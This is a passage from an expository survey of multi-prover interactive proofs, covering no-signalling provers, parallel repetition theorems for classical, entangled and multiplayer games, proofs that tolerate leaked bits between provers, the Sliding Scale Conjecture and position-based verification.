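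Some progress towards a constant number of provers uses very long questions. In *Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies from Linearity Testing*, Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar proved that a well-known exponentially long proof, of which the verifier reads a constant number of entries, remains sound against no-signalling strategies. Holden and Kalai describe this as a protocol with a constant number of provers. Jahanara and colleagues point out that although the verifier reads only 11 entries, the soundness proof requires the strategy to be consistent on far larger sets, of about log²*N* entries.

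Jahanara and colleagues reduced the number of provers to a constant, under the unproven assumption that a certain kind of almost no-signalling strategy is always close to an exactly no-signalling one. Even then, choosing the questions for a computation of *T* steps takes roughly *T*² time, so the result would not give a polynomial-time verifier for EXP. No later work appears to have settled the case of a constant number of provers and short questions.

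### Competing teams

*Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) considers two teams of two no-signalling provers each, one trying to make the verifier accept and the other trying to make it reject. The verifier sends one question to each of the four provers and decides from their answers. A claim is true if the first team has a no-signalling strategy that succeeds with high probability whatever the second team does, and false if the second team has one that succeeds whatever the first team does.

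Gutoski proved that these proofs verify exactly PSPACE, the same class as with a single team of two. Proofs with two competing provers, one on each side, also verify exactly PSPACE, so giving each prover a no-signalling partner does not enlarge the class. Proofs with two teams of classical provers can verify much more, including every problem solvable in exponential time with the help of a solver for NP problems, and therefore all of NEXP.

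The proof uses a parallel algorithm that starts with arbitrary strategies and repeatedly shifts probability towards answers that do better against the other team. These shifts can break the no-signalling condition, so the algorithm allows signalling but subtracts a penalty for it. Gutoski shows that one can turn the resulting strategies into no-signalling ones that do nearly as well. As with Ito's algorithm, a computer can carry out the parallel calculation in polynomial memory. The method works only for a single round of questions and answers, because it is unclear how to keep the results accurate enough with more rounds.

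## Repeating a game in parallel to reduce cheating

Most multi-prover proofs catch cheating provers only some of the time, so the verifier repeats them. Repeating them in sequence is safe, but every run adds a round of questions. Parallel repetition keeps the proof to one round. The verifier draws questions for *n* independent copies of the game, sends each prover all *n* questions at once, and accepts only if the provers win every copy.

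The questions in different copies are independent, but Alice sees all her questions before she answers any of them, so her answer in one copy may depend on her question in another. If a single copy has value *v*, players who treat the copies separately can win all *n* copies with probability *v<sup>n</sup>*, but other strategies sometimes do much better.

### Two copies of the CHSH game

Classical players who treat two copies of the CHSH game separately win both with probability 9/16, but they can raise this to 10/16 with a joint strategy. Both players answer 0 in both copies, except that Alice answers 1 in copy 2 when both her questions are 1, and Bob answers 1 in copy 1 when both his questions are 1. They still win each copy on 12 of the 16 question combinations, the most that classical players can. But they now lose both copies on two combinations instead of one, so they win both on ten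 instead of nine.

To see that 10/16 is the limit, let *W*<sub>1</sub> be +1 if the players win copy 1 and −1 if they lose it, and define *W*<sub>2</sub> in the same way. The probability of winning both copies is

$$\tfrac14\big(1+\langle W_1\rangle+\langle W_2\rangle+\langle W_1W_2\rangle\big)$$

Classical players win a single copy at most 3/4 of the time, so ⟨*W*<sub>1</sub>⟩ and ⟨*W*<sub>2</sub>⟩ are at most 1/2. The last average belongs to an XOR game in which each player has four possible questions, and Tsirelson's vectors give

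$$\langle W_1W_2\rangle=\tfrac1{16}\sum_{x,y}(-1)^{x_1y_1+x_2y_2}\,u_x\cdot v_y\;\le\;\tfrac1{16}\cdot2\cdot2\cdot2=\tfrac12$$

One factor of 2 comes from the four-by-four table of signs, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 2. The other two factors come from the four unit vectors on each side, which form a vector of length 2 when stacked together. Classical players therefore win both copies with probability at most ¼(1 + ½ + ½ + ½) = 10/16.

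For entangled players, ⟨*W*<sub>1</sub>⟩ and ⟨*W*<sub>2</sub>⟩ can reach 1/√2, while the limit on ⟨*W*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub>⟩ is still 1/2. The sum is then exactly the square of the single-copy value:

$$\tfrac14\Big(1+\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}+\tfrac12\Big)=\cos^4(\pi/8)\approx0.729$$

Entangled players gain nothing by linking the two copies. Cleve, Slofstra, Unger and Upadhyay proved that, for every XOR game, the entangled value of any number of copies played in parallel is the product of their individual entangled values.

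In some games a second copy doesn't lower the classical value. Uriel Feige described one in 1991. Each player receives a random bit and answers with a player's name and a bit. They win if both give the same answer and the named player received that bit. To win on three of the four question pairs, they would have to give the same name and bit every time, because any three pairs link all their questions. But the named player receives the other bit in at least one of those three pairs, so the value is 1/2.

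With two copies, both players name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2. Alice guesses that Bob's bit in copy 2 equals her bit in copy 1, and Bob guesses that Alice's bit in copy 1 equals his bit in copy 2. Both guesses are right exactly when these two bits are equal, so the players win both copies with probability 1/2. Similar examples exist for entangled and no-signalling players.

### Raz's theorem for classical players

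These gains cannot continue indefinitely. In 1998 Ran Raz proved that if two classical players cannot win a game every time, their chance of winning *n* copies falls exponentially with *n*. Thomas Holenstein simplified the proof and improved the rate. Let the game's value be 1 − ε, and let *L* be the base-two logarithm of the number of possible answer pairs, or 1 if that is larger. For some constant *c* that is the same for all games, Holenstein's bound is

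$$\mathrm{val}(G^{n})\le \exp\!\big(-c\,\varepsilon^3 n/L\big)$$

The cube makes the guarantee much weaker than multiplication would suggest. If the players lose 1% of single rounds, playing a few hundred copies independently would substantially reduce their chance of winning them all. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees a similar drop only after about a million copies. *Parallel Repetition From Fortification* notes that the dependence on the number of answers is unavoidable, and that Raz's original theorem guarantees only slow decay even for games whose value is close to 0.

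Raz later showed that repetition is indeed slow to reduce cheating in the odd-cycle game. On a cycle with *m* vertices, classical players lose a single round with probability 1/(2*m*). If the winning probabilities of the copies multiplied, about *m* copies would push the value well below 1. In fact it takes about *m*², because players who choose their answers to all *n* copies jointly can keep their probability of losing to about √*n*/*m*, instead of *n*/*m*. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) describes the connection with geometry. Treating the copies separately corresponds to filling *n*-dimensional space with unit cubes, each with surface area 2*n*. Other shapes of volume 1 also fill space without gaps but have a surface area of only about √*n*, and they give the players a better strategy.

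The proof of Raz's theorem considers the copies one at a time. It shows that for a set *C* of copies, the players still lose some other copy fairly often, even given that they have won every copy in *C*. If they nearly always won the remaining copies, they could use their strategy to win a single game with probability above its value, which is impossible.

To do this, Alice and Bob take fresh questions *x* and *y*, place them in a randomly chosen unchecked copy, and try to recreate everything else as it would be if they had already won the copies in *C*. They need a shared record of the questions and answers in *C*, and of one player's question in each of the other copies. Given this record, the questions Alice still has to fill in are independent of Bob's, so each can draw their own.

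Alice and Bob must agree on the record without communicating, although Alice's probabilities for it depend on *x* and Bob's on *y*. They can do this with a shared random list, using a method called correlated sampling. Each entry contains a possible record and a random number between 0 and 1, and each player takes the first entry whose number is below the probability they assign to that record. If their probabilities are close, they nearly always choose the same entry.

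The probabilities are close because winning the copies in *C* gives limited information about the others. The win gives log(1/*p*) bits, and the answers in *C* give at most *L* bits per copy. Spread over the remaining copies, this comes to *t* bits each, which can shift probabilities by at most about √*t*. As long as *t* is below a small multiple of ε², the recreated game is accurate enough that some unchecked copy has a losing probability of at least a constant times ε. Adding that copy to *C* multiplies *p* by about 1 − ε, ignoring constants. The limit on *t* allows about ε²*n* bits in total, enough for about ε²*n*/*L* such steps, which gives the exponent ε³*n*/*L*.

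The probability of winning the repeated game still decays exponentially if the players communicate below a certain rate, which Suruga (2026) determined exactly in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition*.

### Special classes of entangled games

For entangled players, the hard step is to recreate the situation after a win. It now includes a quantum state that may depend on both questions, and the quantities in the classical proof can miss this dependence. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, gives an example with random question bits *x* and *y*:

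$$\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle+(-1)^{xy}|11\rangle\big)$$

Each player's own qubit looks completely random whatever the questions are, so the classical measure of how much one player's view depends on the other's question is zero. But the players cannot prepare this state if each uses only their own question. If they could, measuring the qubits at 45° would give equal answers when the sign is plus and different answers when it is minus. They would then win the CHSH game every time, which Tsirelson's bound rules out.

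Kempe, Regev and Toner got around this problem for unique games, and Dinur, Steurer and Vidick did so for projection games, in which one player's answer determines the other's only winning answer. Jain, Pereszlényi and Yao proved exponential decay for games whose two questions are independent.

Another approach is to change the game before repeating it. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen (2015), in *Anchored parallel repetition for nonlocal games*, replace each player's question, independently and with probability α, by a blank that wins automatically. The players face the original game only when neither question is blank, so a game of entangled value *v* becomes one of value

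$$1-(1-\alpha)^2(1-v)$$

With α = 1/4, a value of 1/2 rises to about 0.72, while a value of 1 stays at 1. The blanks give the players a common starting point that does not depend on the other's question. From there, each player can reach the state for their own question by acting on their own system. Bavarian and colleagues proved exponential decay for every anchored game. The designer of a proof can always add blanks, and Ji and colleagues do so in their compression procedure.

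Without blanks, the best general result for ten years was Henry Yuen's *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games*, from 2016. It shows that the chance of winning all *n* copies is at most a constant times *n*<sup>−1/4</sup> log *n*. Making this bound ten times smaller takes more than 10,000 times as many copies.

### The 2026 results for all entangled games

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced an exponential bound for every two-player entangled game. As Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, states it, a game of entangled value 1 − ε with answer sets *A* and *B* satisfies

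$$\omega^*(G^{n})\le \exp\!\Big(-c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{13}}{\varepsilon+\ln(|A||B|)}\,n\Big)$$

where ω\* is the entangled value. The thirteenth power makes the guaranteed decay extremely slow. At ε = 0.1 it is 10<sup>−13</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−3</sup> for a cube.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model produced the argument. People prepared the manuscript with the same model, which then wrote a formal version in Lean. The day after the announcement, Yuen (2026), a leading expert on the problem, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version but had not checked it himself. He wrote that it starts where his own 2016 argument stopped, and he criticised the manuscript for introducing its key construction late and without explanation.

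Two weeks later, Song's preprint *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) reduced the power from thirteen to three, which matches Holenstein's bound for classical players. Song improved the quantum version of correlated sampling, in which two players who know descriptions of nearly the same entangled state can use enough shared entanglement to produce a state close to it without communicating. OpenAI's version sorted numbers into a grid with sharp boundaries. Song made the boundaries gradual, so a small difference between the descriptions causes a smaller error.

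Jain's manuscript of 15 October gives a different proof of the cubic bound:

$$\omega^*(G^{n})\le \exp\!\big(-c\,\varepsilon^3 n/L\big)$$

Like the classical proof, this proof conditions on the copies already won and spreads a limited amount of information over the others. Jain measures how far the resulting state is from states that keep the original relationship between the two questions. This measure detects the sign in the CHSH example but ignores correlations that were already present in the questions. When the measure is small, each player can work out a description of a state from their own question alone, and the two descriptions nearly agree. The players then use Song's method to prepare the state, and each corrects their part locally.

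Jain's proof replaces OpenAI's construction of the descriptions, so a mistake in that construction would not affect Jain's proof, but a mistake in Song's sampling method would affect both cubic proofs. Jain used ChatGPT for exploration and for checking calculations, and takes responsibility for the result.

Jain also bounds the probability that players win a fraction of at least 1 − ε + δ of the copies, for any δ up to ε:

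$$\exp\!\Big(-c\,\frac{\delta^5 n}{\varepsilon^2L}\Big)$$

This helps a verifier whose honest provers have imperfect equipment. It can accept a few losses and still reject cheating provers with high probability.

### No-signalling players

Holenstein also proved that the winning probability decays exponentially for two no-signalling players. This case is easier than the classical one because the players do not have to agree on a record. After conditioning on the copies already won, the table of answer probabilities for another copy almost satisfies the no-signalling conditions, and with two players, small changes to the table can always make it satisfy them exactly. The bound therefore does not depend on the number of possible answers.

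With three players, repetition can fail to reduce cheating at all. In the anti-correlation game, the verifier sends the question 1 to two players chosen at random and 0 to the third. The two who receive 1 must answer with different bits. Classical players win at most 2/3 of the time, because two of their three prepared answers to question 1 must be equal. No-signalling players can do no better. The no-signalling condition means that each pair's answers have the same probabilities whatever the third player receives, so each pair would differ just as often if all three received 1, and in that case at most two of the three pairs could differ.

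Justin Holmgren and Lisa Yang proved that the no-signalling value of this game stays at 2/3 however many copies the verifier runs in parallel. The players can achieve this value if, with probability 2/3, the two who receive 1 give different answers in every copy and, with probability 1/3, they give equal answers in every copy. The answers are otherwise random bits.

To be no-signalling, the strategy must also cover questions that the verifier never sends, such as 1 for all three players in some copy. In that case, one of the three pairs, chosen at random, gives equal answers in every copy where both its members receive 1, and the other two pairs give different answers. Each pair still differs with probability 2/3, and does so in all its shared copies at once, so no two players can detect what the third received. The strategy wins all *n* copies at once with probability 2/3.

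*Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* (2022) proves that the value of the same repeated game falls exponentially for classical players. One copy of the game has the same value for classical and no-signalling players, but repetition makes the test reliable only against classical ones. Holmgren and Yang also showed that, for no-signalling players, the value of a repeated game either falls exponentially or never drops below some positive constant.

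### Classical games with three or more players

If a game's value for classical players is below 1, the value of the repeated game tends to 0, whatever the number of players. Oleg Verbitsky derived this from a theorem in combinatorics, but the general bound falls too slowly to be useful. For three players it involves log\*, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of a number to bring it down to 1. For a number with almost 20,000 digits, log\* is only 5, and Verbitsky's bound uses functions that grow even more slowly.

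In a two-player game, one can get from any question pair to any other by changing one question at a time, or else split the game into parts where this is possible. The proof for classical players relies on this property, and Dinur, Harsha, Venkat and Yuen extended it to games with more players that have the same property. The proof fails for the GHZ (Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger) game. In this game, the verifier sends one bit to each of three players, with an even number of 1s in total, and the XOR of their answers must be 0 if all the bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. Any two questions determine the third, so one question can't change alone. Entangled players can win this game every time, while classical players win at most 3/4 of the time.

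Researchers have since proved exponential decay for the GHZ game itself. *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* (Liu, Lovett and Mittal, 2026) shows that the value of every three-player game with the same questions, whatever its winning rule, falls at least as fast as exp(−*n<sup>c</sup>*) for some constant *c* above 0. Earlier bounds for these games shrank only polynomially.

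Bhangale and colleagues cover a much larger class of three-player games, but with a far weaker bound. They need only a condition on pairs of players: if one links any two questions that the pair can receive together, all of the pair's questions must be connected. The value of *n* copies is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\log\log\cdots\log n}$$

for large *n*, where the number of logarithms depends only on the number of players. Three logarithms would bring a trillion down to about 2.4, so the bound would still be about 0.4.

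Bhangale and colleagues' condition applies to many natural games that earlier theorems missed. Suppose the verifier picks a random clause from a random formula, sends each of three players one of its variables, and checks that their values satisfy the clause. With *d* variables and many more than *d* clauses, the game's value is close to 7/8. The theorem for connected games needs more than about *d*² log *d* clauses, and a later one with polynomial decay needs about *d*<sup>1.5</sup>, ignoring a small factor. For Bhangale and colleagues' theorem, slightly more than *d* log *d* is enough.

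Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, proved exponential decay for XOR games with any number of players. Their method uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which in this setting means that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The CHSH game shows how it works. Write the players' answers as signs *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*). Applying the inequality twice removes both answers and leaves only the game's own rule:

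$$\Big|\mathbb E\,f(x)g(y)(-1)^{xy}\Big|^4\le \mathbb E\,(-1)^{(x+x')(y+y')}=\tfrac12$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average, and *x*, *x'*, *y* and *y'* are independent random bits. The average on the left is therefore at most 0.841. This is weaker than the true classical limit of 1/2, but the same steps work on many copies at once, and the product of *W* over any *k* copies then averages at most 0.841<sup>*k*</sup>. The formula for winning two copies generalises to an average over all subsets of the copies, which gives

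$$\mathrm{val}(\mathrm{CHSH}^n)\le\Big(\frac{1+0.841}{2}\Big)^n\approx0.92^n$$

This approach fails for the GHZ game if applied directly, because players can do well on products over many copies even though they cannot win the copies themselves. Braverman and Minzer therefore turn a *k*-player game into one with 2*k* players that is at least as easy to win when repeated. They show that if classical players cannot always win the original game, then even commuting-operator players cannot always win the new one. They then use a result about quantum games to obtain a list of the new game's equations that contradict each other, and convert this list into a sequence of Cauchy–Schwarz steps. They report that ChatGPT helped them find the relevant quantum literature and proved an intermediate result that led them to this argument.

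For classical games in general, the gap between Verbitsky's bound and exponential decay remains. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) calls the general question "wide open". Progress is slow because, as the title indicates, better bounds for all games would also solve hard problems about how large a set can be without containing certain patterns.

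The table summarises how the best chance of winning all *n* copies behaves when the value of a single copy is below 1.

| Players | Shared randomness | Entanglement | No-signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Falls exponentially for every game (Raz, Holenstein) | Falls exponentially for every game (OpenAI, Song, Jain) | Falls exponentially for every game (Holenstein) |
| Three or more | Tends to 0 for every game (Verbitsky); falls exponentially for XOR games (Braverman and Minzer) and connected games | Falls exponentially if the players' questions are independent; the 2026 theorems cover only two players | Does not fall at all for some games (Holmgren and Yang) |

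## Provers who leak a limited number of bits

Repeating a game can also protect the verifier when the provers exchange a few bits after they receive their questions. In a single game, one leaked bit can defeat the test. In the CHSH game, for example, Alice can send Bob her question *x* and answer 0. Bob then answers *x* ∧ *y*, and they win every time.

### How a leak differs from a no-signalling correlation

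The PR box also wins the CHSH game every time, but it gives neither player any information about the other's question. Players who leak one bit can reproduce its answer probabilities exactly. They toss a shared coin *r* in advance. Alice sends Bob her question *x* and answers *r*, and Bob, whose question is *y*, answers *r* ⊕ (*x* ∧ *y*). Each player's answers then look like fair coin tosses whatever question the other receives. A verifier who checked the answers for signalling would find none, even though Bob knows Alice's question.

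A leaked bit also lets provers do things that no-signalling correlations cannot. Suppose the verifier sends Alice a random bit and Bob has to name it. No-signalling provers succeed half the time, because Bob's answer cannot depend on Alice's question, but provers always succeed if Alice can leak one bit to Bob.

### When the leak is as long as a question

If Alice can send Bob her whole question *x*, a one-round proof gains nothing from having two provers. Alice answers knowing only *x*, and Bob answers knowing both *x* and his own question *y*. A single prover who answers *x* before receiving *y* is in the same position. So if the two-prover proof is sound against a leak of this length, the verifier could instead ask one prover both questions in that order.

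With a single prover and a fixed number of rounds, a verifier can check only the problems in a class called AM, which are those it can check by sending one message of random coin tosses and reading one reply. One example is deciding whether two graphs differ in structure. AM lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be far smaller than NEXP. The collapse also happens with entangled provers, because a single prover with unlimited computing power can imitate an entangled pair.

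Asadi and colleagues studied leaks that are shorter than the questions. They let the provers exchange ℓ bits, in either direction, after seeing their questions. Honest provers do not need to leak anything, but a false claim must pass with probability at most 1/2 even if the provers use all ℓ bits. For any polynomial ℓ, Asadi and colleagues proved that every problem in NEXP has a two-prover, one-round proof that meets these conditions. If the provers share entanglement, the same holds for every problem in RE. The classes cannot be larger, because a proof that is sound against leaks is also sound without them.

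The verifier has to know the limit in advance so it can make the questions long enough for that limit. No single proof is sound against every polynomial amount of leakage, since a long enough leak would reveal the questions.

### Guessing the conversation

The proof for classical provers replaces the leak with a lucky guess. Suppose the provers can win a game *G* with probability *p* by exchanging ℓ bits. Now forbid them to communicate, but let them toss ℓ extra shared coins before the game. They treat the result as a guess at the conversation they would have had, and then proceed as follows:

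1. Alice reads her question and checks each bit that the guess assigns to her. It must be the bit she would have sent, given the earlier bits in the guess.
2. Bob checks his own bits in the same way.
3. A player whose check fails gives up, and they lose the game. If both checks succeed, each answers as they would have after that conversation.

Once the questions and the players' other shared random numbers are fixed, the players would have exactly one conversation. The guess matches it with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If the guess is wrong, its first wrong bit belongs to one of the players, who notices. The silent players therefore win with probability at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>*p*. Since they do not communicate, this cannot exceed the game's ordinary classical value, so

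$$p\le 2^{\ell}\,\mathrm{val}(G)$$

The cheating devices in the detection loophole, which guess Alice's question in advance, use the same trick with ℓ = 1.

For one CHSH game and one leaked bit, the bound is 2 × 3/4, which is above 1 and so useless. The bound becomes useful with many copies, because the value falls exponentially as the verifier adds copies, while the factor 2<sup>ℓ</sup> stays the same. Without leakage, classical players win *N* copies of the CHSH game with probability at most about 0.809<sup>*N*</sup>, which is about 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for 100 copies. Leaking ten bits can multiply this probability by at most 1,024, to about 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The verifier needs about 3.3 more copies to offset each further leaked bit.

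This limit may be much higher than the players can reach. Alice could use the ten bits to tell Bob ten of her questions, so that they win those copies, and they could play the other 90 in pairs with the strategy that wins two copies 10 times out of 16. They would then win all 100 copies with probability about 6.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, roughly a thousandth of the limit. Asadi and colleagues leave open the best possible trade-off for a small, fixed leak.

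The same bound shows that classical players who leak a limited number of bits cannot always reproduce no-signalling correlations. Players with 1,000 PR boxes win 1,000 copies of the CHSH game every time without communicating. Classical players would have to exchange at least 305 bits to win all the copies even half the time.

### What protection costs

The CHSH game cannot serve as a proof for classical provers, because even honest ones cannot always win it. Asadi and colleagues start from games that honest provers always win, so those provers also win any number of copies. The games must also have answers of constant length, because with longer answers, cheating provers' chance of winning can fall more slowly as the game is repeated. The PCP theorem gives such games for NP, and a scaled-up version gives them for NEXP, with polynomially long questions.

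The verifier then asks *k*ℓ copies at once, for a large constant *k*. For NEXP, the length of the answers is proportional to ℓ, and the length of the questions is ℓ times a polynomial in the input length. For example, if the value of *N* copies fell as 2<sup>−*N*/100</sup>, a protocol that tolerates 1,000 leaked bits would need about 100,000 copies. With 300 bits per question, each prover would receive 30 million bits, about 30,000 times as many as it could leak.

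The guessing step works for any number of provers, but the verifier can offset the leak only if repetition reduces cheating fast enough. Braverman and Minzer still describe exponential decay of the value as a conjecture for general classical games with more than two players. The argument fails completely for the anti-correlation game with three no-signalling players. The value of that game stays at 2/3 under repetition, so allowing for a single leaked bit raises the bound above 1.

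### Leaks between entangled provers

Entangled players can leak qubits as well as bits. The verifier can treat both in the same way because the players can use their entanglement to transfer a qubit by sending two ordinary bits, a procedure called teleportation.

For the halting problem, Asadi and colleagues use a theorem by Jain and Kundu about repeated games in which the two players' questions are independent. Let ν be the probability that the best entangled players lose a single copy. If they exchange *cN* qubits while playing *N* copies, their chance of winning them all is at most

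$$\Big(1-\frac{\nu}{2}+2\sqrt{c}\Big)^{\Omega\left(\nu^2N/\log(|A||B|)\right)}$$

where |*A*||*B*| is the number of possible answer pairs in one copy and Ω hides a constant factor. The expression in brackets is below 1 only if *c* is less than ν²/16. For a game that players lose half the time, this allows less than one leaked qubit for every 64 copies.

Natarajan and Zhang had already constructed a game of this type for the halting problem. Its questions have a fixed length regardless of the program's length, so a fixed number of leaked bits would reveal them in a single copy. Repeating the game a number of times proportional to ℓ, and at least polylogarithmically many times, makes the questions longer than the leak. The answers are longer than the questions by another polylogarithmic factor.

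The guessing argument also works for entangled players. Each measures as if the guessed conversation had taken place and gives up if an outcome contradicts it. But the argument needs the winning probability to decay exponentially under repetition. The polynomial bound that Yuen proved for all entangled games in 2016 would require about 18 trillion copies to offset ten leaked bits, even ignoring its constant and logarithmic factors. The bounds from August 2026 onwards give exponential decay for every two-player game.

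### Leaks in one direction

A verifier can avoid most of the overhead of repetition if only the first prover can leak. In this setting, the verifier questions Alice and receives her answer, and Alice may then send ℓ bits to Bob before the verifier questions him. The same model describes a single device that answers two questions in turn and can store only ℓ bits between them. Asadi and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit on memory could replace a limit on communication, though they add that memory is too cheap for their current bounds to be practical.

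Their second method uses probabilistically checkable proofs, in which the verifier reads *k* entries of a long written proof and checks that they satisfy a condition. The error of such a system is the largest share of conditions that any written proof of a false claim can satisfy. As in the two-prover proof for 3-SAT, Alice must give values that satisfy a random condition, and Bob must give a matching value for one of its *k* entries, chosen at random.

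Without a leak, Bob answers from one fixed list. With ℓ leaked bits, Alice can choose among 2<sup>ℓ</sup> lists after seeing her question. Suppose the error is at most 2<sup>−(ℓ+1)</sup>, so that each list satisfies at most that share of the conditions. Together the lists then cover at most half of the conditions, so with probability at least 1/2 the verifier picks one that no list satisfies. Alice's values must satisfy it, so they differ from Bob's list in at least one entry, and the verifier asks Bob about that entry with probability at least 1/*k*. The provers therefore fail with probability at least 1/(2*k*). For example, if Alice can leak three bits and *k* is 2, an error of 1/16 limits the chance of passing a false claim to at most 3/4.

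Proofs with an error of 1/2 or more are not enough against even one leaked bit, because each condition might then hold for at least one of two lists. This rules out the original PCP theorem and Irit Dinur's later proof of it. Asadi and colleagues instead use a 2025 construction by Bafna, Minzer, Vyas and Yun, which can reach any constant error and produces proofs only slightly longer than the original formula. *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (2026) gives a more elementary construction of proofs with low error.

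This test depends on the restriction to one direction. Suppose each condition links an entry in one table to an entry in another, and Bob uses one bit to tell Alice which table the verifier asked him about. Alice can then give the same value as Bob for that entry and choose a value for the other entry that satisfies the condition, if one exists. Asadi and colleagues believe the restriction is unnecessary, but removing it for conditions of this kind would require a different test.

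For leaks of about log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the formula, they use proofs by Dinur, Harsha and Kindler whose error is one over a polynomial in *n*. The verifier must read slightly more than a constant number of entries, so its chance of catching a false claim shrinks very slowly as *n* grows. The table compares the results and omits constant factors, except in the fourth row's 2 log *n*.

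| Problems checked | Leak | Question length | Answer length | Chance of passing a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP | ℓ bits, both ways | ℓ log *n* | ℓ | at most 1/2 |
| NEXP | ℓ bits, both ways | ℓ × a polynomial in *n* | ℓ | at most 1/2 |
| RE, with entanglement | ℓ bits, both ways | ℓ, or polylog *n* if larger | question length × polylog *n* | at most 1/2 |
| NP | a constant number of bits, one way | 2 log *n* + log log *n* | constant | at most 3/4 |
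| NP | a constant times log *n* bits, one way | log *n* | log *n* × poly(log log *n*) | at most 1 − 1/poly(log log *n*) |

### The Sliding Scale Conjecture

The Sliding Scale Conjecture, made by Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell in 1993, would improve the last row of the table if true. A verifier that tosses about log *n* coins has only polynomially many checks. Some written proof always passes at least one of them, so the error cannot fall below one over a polynomial. The conjecture is that a verifier can reach any error down to this limit while reading only a constant number of entries, if the number of possible values for each entry grows polynomially with one over the error.

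If the conjecture is true, the second method gives proofs for NP that withstand leaks of about log *n* bits. In these proofs, the questions and answers are also about log *n* bits long, and false claims pass with probability at most a constant below 1. Proving that no such proof system exists would therefore refute the conjecture. Asadi and colleagues don't know whether constructing one would prove it.

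The known results fall just short of the conjecture. *PCP Characterizations of NP* proves it when each entry has up to about 2<sup>(log *n*)<sup>β</sup></sup> possible values, for any constant β below 1, but the full conjecture needs β = 1. In late 2025, *SVP$_p$ is Deterministically NP-Hard for all $p > 2$* still treated the full version as open. That paper showed that if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points, to within some power of the grid's dimension, for certain ways of measuring length that do not include the ordinary one.

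By mid-November 2026 nobody appears to have announced a proof or refutation of the Sliding Scale Conjecture, although one of OpenAI's many October manuscripts could bear on it. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) covers two major related results. One is the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz, Khot and others have since studied closely. That conjecture concerns constant error and allows honest provers to fail occasionally, so proving it does not give the polynomially small error that the Sliding Scale Conjecture requires. The other is an OpenAI model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(*n*/√(log *n*)) time. The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't decide whether the proofs in the Sliding Scale Conjecture exist.

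### Quantum questions and classical gossip

In Ben-Or, Hassidim and Pilpel's model, the provers can send each other any number of classical bits but share no entanglement, and the verifier exchanges quantum messages with them. Asadi and colleagues report that such a verifier can still check every problem in NEXP.

Unlimited classical communication is less harmful here because a prover cannot describe an unknown quantum state to another prover. Measuring the state yields only part of the information in it and disturbs the rest. Provers who shared entanglement could teleport the state, so the model has to rule out entanglement as well as quantum messages between provers.

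### Proofs that depend on position and timing

A verifier can make sure that any leak arrives too late, instead of limiting its length. Agaram, Spooner and Zheng analyse proofs in which the verifier has several stations and honest provers stand at known positions (*Quantum Advantage in Proof Systems Without Entanglement*, 2026). They assume that messages travel no faster than light and that computation takes no time. There may be any number of dishonest provers, and they may stand anywhere.

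Suppose two stations are 300 km apart, a distance light covers in one millisecond. If an honest prover is next to each station, as in the relativistic zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier can require replies in under a millisecond and so run any one-round, two-prover proof.

Now suppose each honest prover stands 150 km from its station, on the side away from the other station. The provers are then 600 km apart, but the verifier has to allow each of them a full millisecond, half for the question to arrive and half for the answer to return. That is long enough for a single cheating prover midway between the stations, 150 km from both, to receive both questions, choose the two answers together, and return them. The verifier has in effect questioned one prover, so it can check only problems in PSPACE.

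Agaram and colleagues give an exact rule for what the verifier can check when messages are classical. Each station is the center of a ball that just reaches the nearest honest prover. If the balls around some two stations do not overlap, the verifier can check every problem in NEXP. If every two balls overlap, it can check only PSPACE, because cheating provers at the stations can copy the questions and relay them to each other in time. In the first example the balls are tiny, and in the second they touch at the midpoint.

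Quantum messages change the rule because the provers cannot copy unknown quantum states. If all the balls share a common point, a single prover there can still answer every station, and the class remains PSPACE. But three balls can overlap in pairs without sharing a common point. Agaram and colleagues found an arrangement with overlapping balls in which quantum messages let the verifier check every problem in EXP, while classical messages allow only PSPACE. The stations and honest provers only need to prepare and measure single qubits, using the same 0° and 45° measurements as in the self-tests.

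The verifier encrypts each prover's question with random bits that only someone at the honest prover's position can work out at the right time. If the verifier checked only that a prover was there, cheating provers could redirect the signals towards another station and learn the question in time to use it in their answer to that station. The verifier also requires a prompt acknowledgement that depends on a secret in the signals, and provers who redirect the signals cannot produce this acknowledgement. If the verifier accepts, nobody elsewhere can predict the random bits before a message from the honest position could reach them.

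The encryption prevents answers to one station from depending on the question meant for another prover, but it does not force the provers to answer from fixed lists. Agaram and colleagues therefore combine it with a proof system that is sound against no-signalling provers, so they reach EXP rather than NEXP.

Agaram and colleagues assume that cheating provers share no entanglement before the protocol begins. With unlimited entanglement, the provers could probably use known techniques to imitate a single prover, which would bring the class back down to PSPACE, though the paper does not prove this.

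## Replacing several provers with one by encrypting the questions

A client who rents computing power from one company has only one prover, so it cannot rely on distance and timing to keep provers apart. The prover receives every question and could choose all the answers together. Cryptographers have tried to separate the answers by encrypting each question under its own key. The prover then computes each answer without being able to read the question, so it should be unable to use one question when answering another.

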